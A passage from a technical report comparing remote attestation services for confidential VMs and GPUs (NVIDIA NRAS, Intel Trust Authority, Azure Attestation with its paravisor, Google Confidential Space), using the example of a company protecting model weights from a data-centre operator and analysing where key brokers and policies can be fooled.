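| 7 August 2024 | 1.1.0 | Early access to requests that cover several GPUs |
| 27 August 2024 | 2.0 | Move to a more fault-tolerant platform |
| 22 October 2024 | 3.0 | Stable multi-GPU requests and version 2.0 of the claims |
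| 5 December 2024 | 3.3 | Opt-in for pre-release drivers |
| 29 January 2025 | 3.5 | Support for Blackwell GPUs |
| 2 April 2025 | 4.0.5 | Version 3.0 of the claims |
| 5 August 2025 | 4.0.6 | New format for the header that carries the customer's API key |

In version 2.0 of the claims, a single true-or-false value covered whether the GPU's certificate chain was valid, belonged to NVIDIA, had not expired, contained no revoked certificates and matched the firmware in the report. A relying party could not tell which of these checks had failed. Version 3.0 reports most of them separately, so a relying party can treat an expired certificate differently from a revoked one. The newer endpoints support both versions.

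Even small corrections can affect a customer's policy. Before October 2024, NRAS sometimes returned the error for a failed GPU under the name `gpu0` instead of `gpu-0`. A policy that checked for errors under `gpu-0` would have missed the failure unless another check caught it.

NVIDIA's recent releases have been on the client side, with version 1.0.0 of a new attestation toolkit in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March.

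A draft by staff of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA defines a new results format, a combined token for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The token has an optional field to identify the policies behind each result, which the current NRAS claims lack. If NVIDIA used a new identifier whenever it changed its rules, a broker could require the policy its owner had reviewed, and a change like the one in December 2024 would be visible in the token.

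Tokens that follow the draft would also give more detail about the comparison, listing which measured parts of the GPU matched a manifest, which contradicted one and which had no reference value. In the draft's sample token, the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware have no reference value, yet the GPU's overall status is favourable. The sample is only illustrative and some of its details are inconsistent, but it shows how a GPU could receive a favourable status when some of its parts had not been checked against any reference value, and how a relying party could learn this from the token.

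### Which VM the GPU is attached to

A GPU token shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed a particular nonce while running firmware that NVIDIA recognises. It does not show which VM the GPU is attached to, because the GPU claims include the card's model and identifier but nothing that identifies a VM.

Malicious software in a VM could exploit this by forwarding the nonce to a genuine GPU in another server and presenting that GPU's report as its own, even if the VM has only an unprotected GPU or none. The processor's quote and the GPU's token would both be genuine. Using one nonce for both shows only that they answer the same request. It does not prevent the attack, because the software can forward the shared nonce to the other server.

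One remedy is to link the GPU's evidence to the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds the NVIDIA report and information about the server in the TDX quote, in a field that the VM can fill with its own data. That field holds only 64 bytes, so such a design has to hash the full report. Once the processor has signed the quote, nobody can pair it with a different GPU's report without detection.

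The signature proves which report the VM presented, but not that the report came from the GPU the VM is using. Malicious software could embed another GPU's report just as easily. The company therefore has to use the CPU's evidence to check that the VM runs an approved driver and approved attestation software, and rely on that software to take the report from the right GPU. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of the Kubernetes system for managing servers, accordingly treats the CPU as the trust anchor and checks the GPU's evidence alongside the CPU's measurement.

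Kostal and colleagues add a field for this question, which records as true, false or unknown whether all the components in the token are provably bound to each other. Under the draft, a relying party is expected to release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the rest. Another new field records the purpose of each GPU appraisal. A GPU can also answer attestation requests from outside the VM, for checks on the data centre's infrastructure, and this field prevents someone from passing off the result of such a check as one for confidential computing.

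The draft's guarantee holds only for a fixed set of hardware. The result describes the machine at the time the VM collected the evidence, so the platform must prevent anyone from adding a GPU later. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A model too large for one GPU may need those links, and its owner would then need guidance that the draft does not provide. NRAS can appraise NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips, which connect GPUs to each other, but this takes separate requests, and the relying party must check those results too.

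## Intel Trust Authority

NVIDIA's service verifies only GPUs. Intel Trust Authority covers both the processor and the GPU, appraising the processor's quote itself and obtaining the GPU result from NVIDIA. Intel promotes it as a "neutral third-party verifier", separate from the cloud provider that runs the machine. However, it is not independent of Intel's own products, since on a TDX machine Intel also made the processor, certifies its keys and rates its patch levels.

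### From Project Amber to a free service

Intel announced the service in May 2022 under the code name Project Amber (Intel, 2022). Stone (2022) wrote in *Intel announces Project Amber, with the goal of independent trust assurance* that it would give organisations remote, third-party verification in a range of environments. Intel opened it to a limited group in August 2023 and to the public a month later, under its present name. Rao, an Intel vice president, described the goal in *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability* as a "unified, independent assessment" across clouds and customers' own data centres.

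At first, customers had to arrange a subscription with Intel. According to Intel's release notes (2025), general support for NVIDIA's H100 began in September 2024, and subscriptions became free in June 2025 for customers who use TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud. Intel offered no support to customers outside those three clouds.

Intel still provides the service free, with optional paid support, and names the same three clouds. Some customers also use it outside those clouds. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, written by staff of Manifold Labs and Intel, describes Targon, a live platform that rents out anonymous owners' machines and verifies them with Trust Authority.

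### One TDX appraisal

For the company's VM, an appraisal runs as follows:

1. Software in the VM asks Intel for a nonce. Intel returns a random value and a time, with its signature.
2. The VM hashes the nonce together with its public key and any other data it wants to pass on. The SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes long, which exactly fills the part of the quote reserved for the VM's own data.
3. The VM obtains the quote and sends it to Intel with the nonce and the unhashed data. The request also carries an API key, which belongs to a customer's subscription, and it may name policies to apply.
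4. Intel recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the quote. A match shows that the VM had this nonce and this public key when it requested the quote.
5. Intel checks the quote's signature, certificates and revocation status, and looks up the platform's patch status in its latest data.
6. Intel applies a built-in default policy, followed by the customer's own policies, if there are any.
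7. Intel signs a token and returns it to the VM.

According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), the default policy checks only that the chain of trust is unbroken and that the components that produce quotes, such as the quoting enclave, are up to date. If either check fails, Intel returns an error and no token. The policy doesn't cover which software the VM runs or whether the platform as a whole is patched. Customers can neither read nor change it, and Intel warns them never to rely on it alone.

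### What the token contains

The broker first has to check the token's signature. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) advises it to download the signing certificates from Intel's published address and choose the one that matches the key ID in the token. The token also contains an address for the keys, but a broker that used that address could verify a forged token with the forger's own key.

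Intel's June 2026 sample with the two Blackwell GPUs also covers the TDX machine that uses them. These are its main claims:

| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `tdx_mrtd` | 91eb2b44… | Initial contents of the VM, including its virtual firmware |
| `tdx_rtmr0` | 59dc57e1… | Configuration of the virtual firmware |
| `tdx_rtmr1` | 70c3be9f… | Operating system loader and kernel |
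| `tdx_rtmr2` | 3142d247… | Operating system applications |
| `tdx_mrseam` | 49b66faa… | Intel's TDX module |
| `tdx_is_debuggable` | false | The VM is not in debug mode, which would expose its memory to the host |
| `attester_tcb_status` | OutOfDate | Patch status of the platform |
| `attester_tcb_date` | 14 May 2025 | Date of the platform's patch level |
| `attester_advisory_ids` | Six advisories | Security advisories that help explain the status |
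| `tcbevaluationdatanumber` | 21 | Round of updates that Intel judged the platform against |
| `attester_runtime_data` | A nonce and a public key | Data supplied by the VM |
| `cvm_compliance_status` | not_provided | Result of comparing the firmware with the cloud's reference values |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | NVIDIA's overall result for the GPUs |

The token expires five minutes after Intel issues it, which limits how long the VM can keep presenting it.

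The sample token is valid even though the platform is out of date and has six advisories against it. The token also lists no customer policy. A broker that checked only Intel's signature and the overall GPU result would send the model key to this machine.

### Writing a policy

A customer's policy is a short program in Rego that tests the claims. The company might write this one, with the measurements shortened here:

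```
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "91eb2b44..."
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "70c3be9f..."
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "3142d247..."
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
}
```

The policy matches only if every line inside the braces holds. With the full measurements filled in, the machine in Intel's sample would satisfy every line except the one that requires an up-to-date platform, so the policy would not match.

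The company uploads the policy to Intel, which gives it an ID and computes a hash of it. The company can then attach the policy to its API key or name it in each request, with at most ten policies per request. Intel reports the outcome in two lists in the token, `policy_ids_matched` and `policy_ids_unmatched`, and puts the policy's hash next to its ID so a relying party can tell whether the policy has changed since the upload.

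Small mistakes can stop a policy from ever matching. The TDX example in Intel's *Attestation policies* (2024), written for the older policy format, requires `attester_tcb_status` to equal "OK", which is not one of the status values Intel documents. It also compares the TDX module's security version with the string "2", but Intel's sample tokens give that version as a number, and Rego does not treat the two as equal. A customer who copied the example would have a policy that rejected every machine. If the broker ignored the policy lists, it would still release keys, so the customer might not notice the mistake.

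### How a careless broker gives away the key

Suppose the company attaches its policy to its API key, and the data centre's operator starts the near-copy that writes the weights to disk. The near-copy runs on genuine, patched hardware, so its quote passes Intel's checks. But its altered program produces a different value of `tdx_rtmr2`, so the quote fails the company's policy.

Intel still signs a token, as it does by default. The token contains the near-copy's public key and lists the company's policy as unmatched. A broker that checks only the token's signature and expiry will encrypt the model key with that public key. The operator then has the weights, even though Intel's service reported the failure correctly.

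By default, Intel issues a token even when a policy fails, so a relying party can read why a machine failed and decide whether to repair it or take it out of service. This default is dangerous for key release. Since April 2024, a request has been able to set the `PolicyMustMatch` option to true, which makes Intel withhold the token if any policy fails.

The option protects the company only if someone it trusts sends the request. In the passport model, the VM sends the request, so the near-copy can leave the option off. The near-copy may also avoid the company's policy, because policies named in a request replace those attached to the API key. If the company's account still held an old policy that tested only for debug mode, the near-copy could name that one and pass.

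A broker should therefore look for the ID of the company's own policy among the matched policies and compare its hash with that of the version the company reviewed. Checking that `policy_ids_unmatched` is absent is not enough, because Intel omits it both when every policy matched and when the request had no policies. Requiring at least one matched policy is not enough either, because the operator could open its own subscription, write a policy that the near-copy satisfies, and receive a token that lists only that policy, as matched. The token would not show whose subscription was used, because Intel's full list of claims includes none that identifies the customer's account.

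In the background-check model, the broker sends the request itself, so it can keep the API key away from the VM, choose the policies and switch on `PolicyMustMatch`. Targon roughly follows this model. When it builds an encrypted VM, it computes the measurements that the VM should produce and stores them in its key broker with the VM's disk key. As the VM starts, a small program inside it sends a quote to the broker, which forwards the quote to Intel. The broker also compares the measurements with the stored ones, and it releases the disk key only if they match and Intel's verification succeeds. Running VMs must attest again about every 72 minutes, and Targon stops giving work to any that fail.

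Targon relies on Intel to authenticate the evidence but decides itself which software may have the key. It would still be exposed to a false token. Its designers assume that Trust Authority verifies evidence correctly, and they do not try to counter the theft of Intel's or NVIDIA's root signing keys.

### Two vendors behind one token

Intel appraises only part of a machine that has GPUs. In composite attestation, which Intel recommends for such machines, it relies on NVIDIA's NRAS for the GPU claims and copies them into its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and Intel has validated the arrangement for the H100 and the B200. (Intel can also run an NVIDIA verifier locally, mainly to depend less on NRAS being available.)

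Intel relays NVIDIA's negative findings as well as its positive ones. In one of Intel's sample tokens, the processor is up to date but one of the H100's measurements differs from the reference value. Intel still issues the token, which lists two of the customer's policies as matched and two as unmatched. In a newer sample with two GPUs, the first passes and the second fails, so the overall result is false. The second GPU's `measres` claim reads "comparison-fail", although NVIDIA's own guide gives the failing value as "fail". A policy that rejected only "fail" would accept this GPU unless it also checked the overall result, which is another reason to require "success".

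The broker can't check NVIDIA's part of the token separately. In Intel's samples, the GPU section names NVIDIA as the issuer, but the token's only signature is Intel's. If NVIDIA approved a bad GPU, Intel would pass the error on, since it doesn't repeat the comparison with the reference values. The broker also couldn't tell if someone at Intel had altered the GPU claims before signing.

Intel and NVIDIA do not check each other in this arrangement. Intel alone can produce a false result for the processor, and either company can produce one for a GPU. A broker that wanted NVIDIA's signature would also have to obtain a token from NRAS and confirm that both tokens described the same GPUs.

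### Firmware measurements that the cloud supplies

Intel's independence from the cloud provider is weakest for the VM's virtual firmware, which runs first when the VM starts. The cloud provider normally supplies this firmware, and the processor measures it into `tdx_mrtd`. The company whose application runs in the VM can compute the right measurements for that application, but it did not build the firmware and must get the firmware's reference value from elsewhere.

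Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) describes two ways for customers to get a reference value. They can start a VM they believe to be good and record its measurement, or, on Google Cloud only, they can import values that Google publishes. Intel added the import in June 2025 and updates the values automatically. By June 2026, Intel's tokens also included the claim `cvm_compliance_status`. To set it, Intel compares the firmware with values published by cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft. The result can be `gcp_compliant_cvm`, `azure_compliant_cvm` or `not_provided`.

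Recording a measurement from a running VM protects against later changes, but not against firmware that was already bad when the customer took the measurement. If the customer instead imports the cloud provider's reference values, a match shows only that the provider approved the firmware. This helps against an intruder or rogue technician who can replace firmware on a server but cannot sign new reference values. It does not protect against the provider, which could change the firmware and publish a matching value.

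The cloud providers do not supply reference values for the kernel. Customers can collect these themselves or rely on secure boot, which accepts any kernel with an approved signature. Secure boot is easier to maintain because a signed update needs no new reference value, but it also accepts old signed kernels with known flaws unless someone has blocked them. Neither method covers the application. On Azure, the kernel measurements come through a vTPM that Microsoft's paravisor provides, so customers must also trust the paravisor.

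Google lets customers of Confidential Space choose Intel as their verifier, which Intel (2025) claims "removes Google from the trust boundary". However, Google still supplies the reference values for the firmware and the operating system image, and Intel updates its catalogue when Google changes its images. Intel enforces Google's values through a default policy that customers cannot see.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test the arrangement in spring 2025. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that the arrangement "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". But their list of threats supports a more limited conclusion. Intel downloads the reference values and policies from a store on Google's infrastructure and checks Google's signature on them. An insider or a government with access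 to that store could alter them, and Intel would then accept a VM with modified firmware that leaks the customer's data.

Intel's signature check would stop someone who could change the files, unless they could also sign on Google's behalf. To guard against that, the reviewers suggest that Google require several people to approve each change. They also note that an attacker inside Intel's service would need an accomplice at Google to succeed, but they don't say whether an attack on Google's store would need one at Intel. Google runs both that store and the servers, so an attack from within Google might need no help from Intel.

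Trust Authority is therefore only partly independent of the cloud provider. Google and Microsoft cannot make a fake processor look genuine or an unpatched one look current, because Intel judges both from its own data. They also cannot change which application the customer accepts, if the customer specifies it in its policy. But when Intel takes the firmware's reference values from the cloud provider, the customer still trusts the provider to say which firmware is safe.

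The company can make part of that decision itself by listing exact firmware measurements in its own policy and adding a new one only after reviewing it. A change to a value at Google would then not affect the company's policy. However, VMs with updated firmware would fail the policy check until someone at the company approved the update, and the review is of little use unless the company can inspect what the firmware does.

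### AMD processors and customers in China

Customers can benefit from Trust Authority's independence only if it supports their processor. Intel began testing support for AMD's SEV-SNP in June 2024 on Pilot, a separate environment for previews. In May 2025 it extended the preview to SEV-SNP machines on Azure, still only on Pilot and only for customers who asked an Intel representative for access. Intel's current list of supported technologies includes its own SGX and TDX, physical and virtual TPMs, and NVIDIA GPUs, but not SEV-SNP.

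Intel advertises a single policy that works across clouds, but in practice it works only on clouds with Intel processors. If the company rented an AMD machine with an H100, Trust Authority could still obtain a verdict on the GPU alone, but the company would need a different verifier for the AMD report.

Intel runs the service from two regions, one for the European Union and one for the United States and the rest of the world, each with its own addresses. Intel excludes customers residing in the People's Republic of China, without mentioning where the machine is. A company based in Shanghai that rented a TDX machine in Frankfurt would therefore have to use another verifier.

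## Microsoft Azure Attestation and the paravisor

Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation, appraises confidential VMs on both AMD and Intel processors, whereas Intel Trust Authority supports AMD machines only in a preview. Customers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can choose another verifier, but they must still use Microsoft's paravisor, a layer of software inside its confidential VMs. Nearly all the evidence about the customer's own system passes through the paravisor, so changing verifiers does not end the customer's reliance on Microsoft.

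### Why Microsoft's software runs inside the VM

An operating system expects certain hardware, such as an interrupt controller, which signals when a device needs attention. In an ordinary VM, the host imitates this hardware by reading and changing the VM's processor state, but a confidential VM blocks that access. Either the operating system has to be adapted, or software inside the VM has to take over the host's work. *Confidential VMs on Azure* (Perezvargas, 2023) explains that Microsoft moved this work into the paravisor so that customers could run their existing systems in confidential VMs with little or no change.

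Windows was hard to support without a paravisor. According to Microsoft's 2024 announcement, *OpenHCL*, Windows drivers rely directly on the interrupt controller, and the first AMD processors that Azure used for confidential VMs could not virtualise it in hardware. Windows also needs a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and records a computer's boot measurements. The paravisor provides a software version, the vTPM. At the time of the announcement, every confidential VM Azure rented out had a paravisor, and customers could run Windows versions almost ten years old. Microsoft planned to keep the paravisor for Windows and had not decided what to do for future versions of Linux.

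### What the customer's system can and cannot see

AMD's processors divide a confidential VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (most powerful) to 3. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* page, the paravisor runs at level 0 and the customer's operating system runs at level 2. On Intel processors, the paravisor runs in the outer VM and the operating system runs in a second VM nested inside it.

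In both arrangements, the processor blocks the operating system from accessing the paravisor's memory, which holds the vTPM's signing key. Without this protection, an attacker who broke into the customer's kernel could read the key and sign false boot measurements, and the machine would keep passing attestation.

The operating system has no such protection from the paravisor. The paravisor encrypts the VM's memory before the operating system starts, and it takes part whenever the operating system shares memory with the host. A malicious paravisor could therefore share the memory that holds the company's decrypted weights with the host. The processor would not stop it, because the hardware protects the VM from outside software and the paravisor is inside the VM. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the paravisor "must be trusted by the guest OS".

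The barrier that protects the vTPM's key also prevents the company's software from inspecting the paravisor while it runs, so the company has to judge the paravisor from its measurement.

### The evidence, link by link

On AMD machines, the processor measures the paravisor, the virtual firmware and the configuration that Azure supplies at launch, as slides in Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024) show. The paravisor starts first and requests a hardware report from the processor. It puts a hash of a separate block of runtime data in the report's field for the requester's data. That block contains the vTPM's public attestation key, some of the VM's settings and 64 bytes that software in the VM can supply, according to Microsoft's overview of the design.

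The virtual firmware starts next, followed by the bootloader and the kernel. As each component loads, a hash of it goes into the vTPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can change a PCR only by adding a new hash, which the vTPM combines with the old value, so the final value depends on everything that loaded and in what order. When a verifier requests evidence, the vTPM signs the PCR values together with a nonce. This signed statement is called a TPM quote.

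A verifier can work through the evidence in this order:

1. Check the hardware report's signature and certificates, which lead back to AMD or Intel.
2. Compare the measurement in the report with a reference value for the paravisor and virtual firmware.
3. Hash the runtime data and compare the result with the hash in the report.
4. Take the vTPM's public key from the runtime data and use it to check the TPM quote's signature and nonce.
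5. Replay the event log, a list of what loaded during boot, to confirm that it produces the PCR values in the quote, then compare its entries with the expected bootloader and kernel.

The example in docs.rs' *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, the documentation for an open-source library that reads evidence from Azure's TDX machines, performs steps 3 and 4 in a few lines. It also asks Azure's metadata service to turn the processor's report into a signed quote, then saves the quote to a file without checking it. The example never checks the paravisor's measurement, so a developer who did only what it does would know that some paravisor had supplied the key, but not which one. A remote verifier would also have to repeat step 3 with the signed quote, because the example uses the local report.

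The chip maker and Microsoft vouch for different parts of the chain:

| Link | What it establishes | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the hardware report | A genuine processor at a known patch level produced it | AMD or Intel |
| Measurement in the hardware report | The VM started with a particular paravisor and virtual firmware | AMD or Intel for the hash, Microsoft for the software |
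| Hash of the runtime data | The paravisor supplied this vTPM key | AMD or Intel for the hash, Microsoft for the contents |
| Signature on the TPM quote | The vTPM recorded these boot measurements | Microsoft, which wrote the vTPM |
| Event log | These components produced the measurements | No one needs to, because the verifier can recompute it |

The signature from AMD or Intel proves that software with a certain hash started in the VM and supplied a certain key, but not that the software keeps the matching private key secret or records the boot accurately. A malicious paravisor could start the near-copy that steals weights and sign the PCR values of the approved system. Every signature would be valid, and only the paravisor's measurement could reveal the substitution.

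Microsoft also issues a certificate for the vTPM's key. In *SoK*, a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) verified this certificate against a key in an Azure FAQ. However, they found the certificate authority poorly documented and could not tell how the vTPM's key was generated. A verifier that takes the key from the runtime data does not need the certificate, because the hardware report already links the key to the paravisor.

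### How recent the evidence is

Verifiers have had trouble telling how old Azure's hardware report is. When Scopelliti and colleagues tested Azure's AMD machines in March 2024, they could obtain only a report from boot time, without their own nonce. They concluded that a verifier could not distinguish a legitimate report from a replayed one. Eisoldt and colleagues found the same a year later.

The TPM quote contains a new nonce, so anyone replaying an old hardware report would also need the vTPM key named in the report. That key should never leave the paravisor, so the protection against replay also depends on Microsoft's code. The 64-byte field in Microsoft's overview is a more direct remedy. Software in the VM writes its data to an address in the vTPM, and the paravisor includes it in the runtime data. A nonce sent this way would show that the hardware report is new, provided the paravisor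 requests another report after the write.

The AMD report gives the privilege level of the software that requested it. Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, tested attestation on several clouds and was puzzled to find level 0 in Azure's reports, although Microsoft puts the customer's system at level 2. The level is 0 because the paravisor requests the report on Azure.

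### Why the company's TDX policy fails on Azure

The policy the company wrote for Intel Trust Authority is valid for TDX but would not work on Azure. It requires particular values of `tdx_rtmr1` and `tdx_rtmr2`, the runtime registers that cover the kernel and the rest of the operating system. In Suzaki's test, all four runtime registers contained only zeros on Azure, whereas three had nonzero values on Google's cloud. Azure records the customer's boot in the vTPM instead.

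The company might respond by copying the register values from an Azure VM it trusts into its policy. The policy would then match, but it would be testing for zeros, so the near-copy would pass those two lines as well. The company has to test the PCR values or the event log instead.

Azure Attestation reported the firmware measurement, `tdx_mrtd`, as a value beginning `fe27b2aa`, while another tool in the same test printed the same bytes in reverse order. A reference value copied from one tool into a policy for the other would never match.

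### The automatic check at each boot

Azure Attestation has two uses for confidential VMs. One is visible to customers, and the other is a platform check that runs automatically whenever a confidential VM starts. Microsoft's description covers AMD machines, where the paravisor sends the hardware report to Azure Attestation. The service validates the firmware measurements and issues a token, which Azure uses to obtain keys from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key storage service, or from Managed HSM, a version that keeps keys in dedicated security hardware. The keys decrypt the vTPM's saved state and unlock the operating system's disk. According to Perezvargas, the VM does not boot if the check fails.

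As the system loads, secure boot also verifies the signatures of the startup components, and the vTPM releases the disk key only if the firmware and boot sequence are unaltered. Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, describes the whole process as two chains of trust, one leading from AMD's root key to the secrets the vTPM needs and the other starting from the vTPM. Red Hat notes that unlocking the vTPM appears to rely on proprietary Microsoft software.

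This check protects a customer from an intruder who alters the firmware on one of Azure's servers, because a VM with altered firmware would not get the keys to the customer's disk. It protects much less against Microsoft, which wrote the firmware, decides which measurements pass and runs the verifier. Customers can manage the disk keys themselves, but Microsoft still decides whether the firmware is acceptable.

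The company also cannot tell from the check which program is running. If an attacker started the near-copy as a new VM with its own disk, the VM would use Azure's standard paravisor and firmware and boot normally.

### Guest attestation and secure key release

The company has to request guest attestation to get evidence about its own software. Software in the VM collects the TPM quote, the event log, the hardware report and the certificates, and sends them to Azure Attestation. The service verifies the chain, applies a policy and returns a token signed inside an enclave. Microsoft uses the enclave to keep its own operations staff out of the trusted computing base.

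Customers can create their own attestation providers, which are instances of the service with custom policies. These policies can determine whether the service issues a token, so a broker that checked only the signature would be safer with a strict Azure policy than with Intel's default. But the near-copy could send its evidence to a provider with looser rules, just as it could use another Intel subscription. The company should therefore release its key only for tokens from the provider it configured.

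The policy also needs measurements that cover the company's program. The PCRs in the quote cover the boot process, and an altered application does not necessarily change them. One way to cover the program is to use dm-verity and pass the disk's expected hash to the kernel as a start-up parameter, as Scopelliti and colleagues describe. The boot measurements then include the hash, so altering the program on the disk would either change the measured hash or make the disk fail its check.

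A relying party can have its own data included in the token to confirm that the token was issued in response to its request. Eisoldt and colleagues point out that the hardware report the token is based on may still be old.

Key Vault and Managed HSM can act as the relying party, an arrangement Microsoft calls secure key release. In the running example, the company stores the model key in Managed HSM and sets the conditions for its release. The VM gets a token from Azure Attestation and presents it to Managed HSM, which releases the key if the token meets the conditions.

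Microsoft promotes this arrangement for protecting AI models on its NCCads H100 v5 machines, which combine AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Azure Attestation assesses the confidential VM, while NVIDIA's own attestation provides the evidence about the GPU. The company's release conditions would have to account for both.

In an article for government agencies, Microsoft (2026) says that confidential VMs let customers "verify runtime environments independently". With secure key release, the customer's check does not depend on the particular server or the staff who maintain it, but it does depend on Microsoft, which wrote the paravisor, appraises the evidence and stores the key. The customer can reduce that dependence by keeping the model key in its own broker outside Azure. Microsoft could then no longer release the key directly, but a false token or false evidence from the paravisor could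 still cause the broker to release it.

### What changes with another verifier

The company can also stop relying on Azure Attestation for guest attestation. Suzaki checked Azure's evidence with open-source tools and Intel's verification library, and Intel Trust Authority also accepts evidence from Azure's TDX machines. In either case, Azure still runs its own check at boot.

Intel (2025) describes how its service handles the vTPM. The client program collects a TDX quote and a TPM quote. Intel verifies the TDX quote as usual, takes the vTPM's public key from the accompanying runtime data, and uses that key to check the TPM quote. If the client sends only the vTPM's evidence, verification fails because nothing connects the key to a processor. This procedure doesn't depend on the certificate that Microsoft issues for the vTPM's key.

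On request, Intel also replays the event log and reports whether secure boot was on and which kernel loaded. Azure's TDX machines have IMA switched on by default, and Intel can include IMA's log of file measurements in the token. A policy can therefore check individual hashes of files that load after the kernel.

All these findings depend on the paravisor that produced the TPM quote. Intel can confirm that a genuine processor measured a paravisor with a particular hash, but it still needs a reference value to decide whether that hash is acceptable. In the policy format that Intel documented in July 2025, the customer supplies it:

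```
my_reference_values := {
  "mrtds": [
    {
      "key": "94c0df4d...",
      "value": {
        "bios_release": "4.1",
        "cloud_provider": "azure"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `key` is the accepted measurement. The `value` is a note the customer writes for its own use, so the label "azure" doesn't show that Microsoft published the measurement or that anyone examined the software behind it. On Azure, the customer can get the measurement by starting a VM with Microsoft's paravisor and recording the resulting hash.

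Whether the company records the hash itself or relies on Intel's `azure_compliant_cvm` result, it accepts a paravisor that Microsoft chose. Either way, neither Intel nor the company has examined what the paravisor does with the weights.

Some vendors openly acknowledge that they trust Azure's closed-source firmware. Edgeless Systems, for example, documents it as part of the trusted computing base of Constellation, its confidential version of Kubernetes. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded more generally that an outside verifier such as Intel's cannot increase the assurance a customer can get without trusting the cloud provider.

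Changing verifiers still has some value. The broker would no longer accept tokens from Azure Attestation, so nobody at Microsoft could obtain the company's key by forging one. A recorded measurement would also expose a version of the paravisor made for one customer, although the company would need some way to tell it from a routine update.

Azure's confidential container groups depend less on the vTPM but still require customers to trust Microsoft's software. Eisoldt and colleagues report that privileged containers can request reports directly from an AMD processor. Each report includes a hash of a policy in which the customer lists the permitted container contents, commands and settings. A Microsoft program inside the VM enforces this policy, and when the researchers examined the service in 2025, that program and the operating system beneath it were closed source. The hash proved which policy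 the customer had asked for, but not that Microsoft's program enforced it.

### What OpenHCL changes

Microsoft has since published the source code of a newer paravisor, OpenHCL. It consists of a boot loader, a small Linux kernel and OpenVMM, which runs virtual machines and is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. When Microsoft announced OpenHCL in 2024, more than 1.5 million Azure VMs had used it in the previous month, but Microsoft had yet to extend it to confidential VMs. In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure's confidential VMs still used the closed-source paravisor.

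That changed on 26 February 2026, when simranparkhe (2026), in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*, described Microsoft's new Intel-based machines as its first confidential offering to use OpenHCL. According to a later Microsoft article on OpenVMM, Microsoft had built the machines' paravisor support in public with Intel's help. The machines were first available in two regions in the western United States, and Microsoft later listed five regions, including one in Europe.

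Customers, or experts they hire, can now read the code to find out how the vTPM generates its key, whether the key can leave the paravisor, when the paravisor requests a new hardware report and when it shares memory with the host. Outsiders could not settle these questions before. The findings apply to the company's VM only if Azure is running the same code.

To find out, the company would have to link the source code to the measurement in its own hardware report. According to the security company Quarkslab, OpenHCL is distributed as a file that contains what a host needs to launch the VM, together with information for the launch measurement, and anyone can build the file from source or download a finished copy. In principle, the company could build the file, calculate the measurement the processor should produce and compare it with the one in the report.

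The comparison would work only if the company knew the exact version and build settings that Azure had deployed, and if the same source always produced an identical file. The company would also need the matching virtual firmware, because the processor measures it along with the paravisor. In its February announcement, Microsoft promises more "transparency and verifiability" but gives neither the measurements of the deployed builds nor instructions for reproducing them. According to Constellation's documentation at the time of writing, Azure's firmware could be treated as verifiable only if its builds were reproducible, and that condition had not been met.

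A public record of deployed builds would help with a different problem, a special version made for one target. Microsoft already keeps such a record for some services, including Azure Attestation and Managed HSM, but not for the paravisor. The record is a ledger of signed software releases, and Microsoft can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. If the ledger covered the paravisor, a customer could check that the paravisor in its VM was a version that Microsoft had disclosed to everyone.

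OpenHCL may also not help the company with the secret weights yet. Azure's H100 machines use AMD processors, and the February announcement covers only Intel ones. Microsoft had released its newest AMD-based confidential VMs by the end of January, before its first confidential offering with OpenHCL. Its later article describes continuing work on the paravisor for AMD. Unless Microsoft has since moved the H100 machines to OpenHCL, the company would be entrusting its weights to a paravisor whose source code it cannot read.

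## Google Cloud Attestation and Confidential Space

Confidential Space is Google's hardened system image for running one container (a program packaged with the files it needs). Google's verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, issues a token that identifies the container by its hash, so customers can check their own program with a single line of policy. Azure customers have to add their own mechanism, such as dm-verity, before a token can show which program is running. Google keeps the reference values and appraisal policies for the underlying firmware and operating system, so customers receive only Google's conclusions about those layers.

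Confidential Space became generally available in March 2023 and at first ran only on AMD processors. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* record general support for Intel TDX in March 2025 and for NVIDIA's H100 in April 2026. Confidential Space's verifier also covers ordinary confidential VMs and Kubernetes nodes.

### A system that runs one container

The person who starts a VM normally controls everything in it, but in Confidential Space the data's owner may distrust that person, the operator. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* explains how the VM image keeps the operator out. Google builds the image from Container-Optimized OS, its slimmed-down Linux, and switches off remote login, start-up scripts and Google's own management agents. dm-verity protects the system disk against changes, and a key that lasts only until the next boot encrypts the partition that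 holds the container. A program called the launcher downloads and runs the container.

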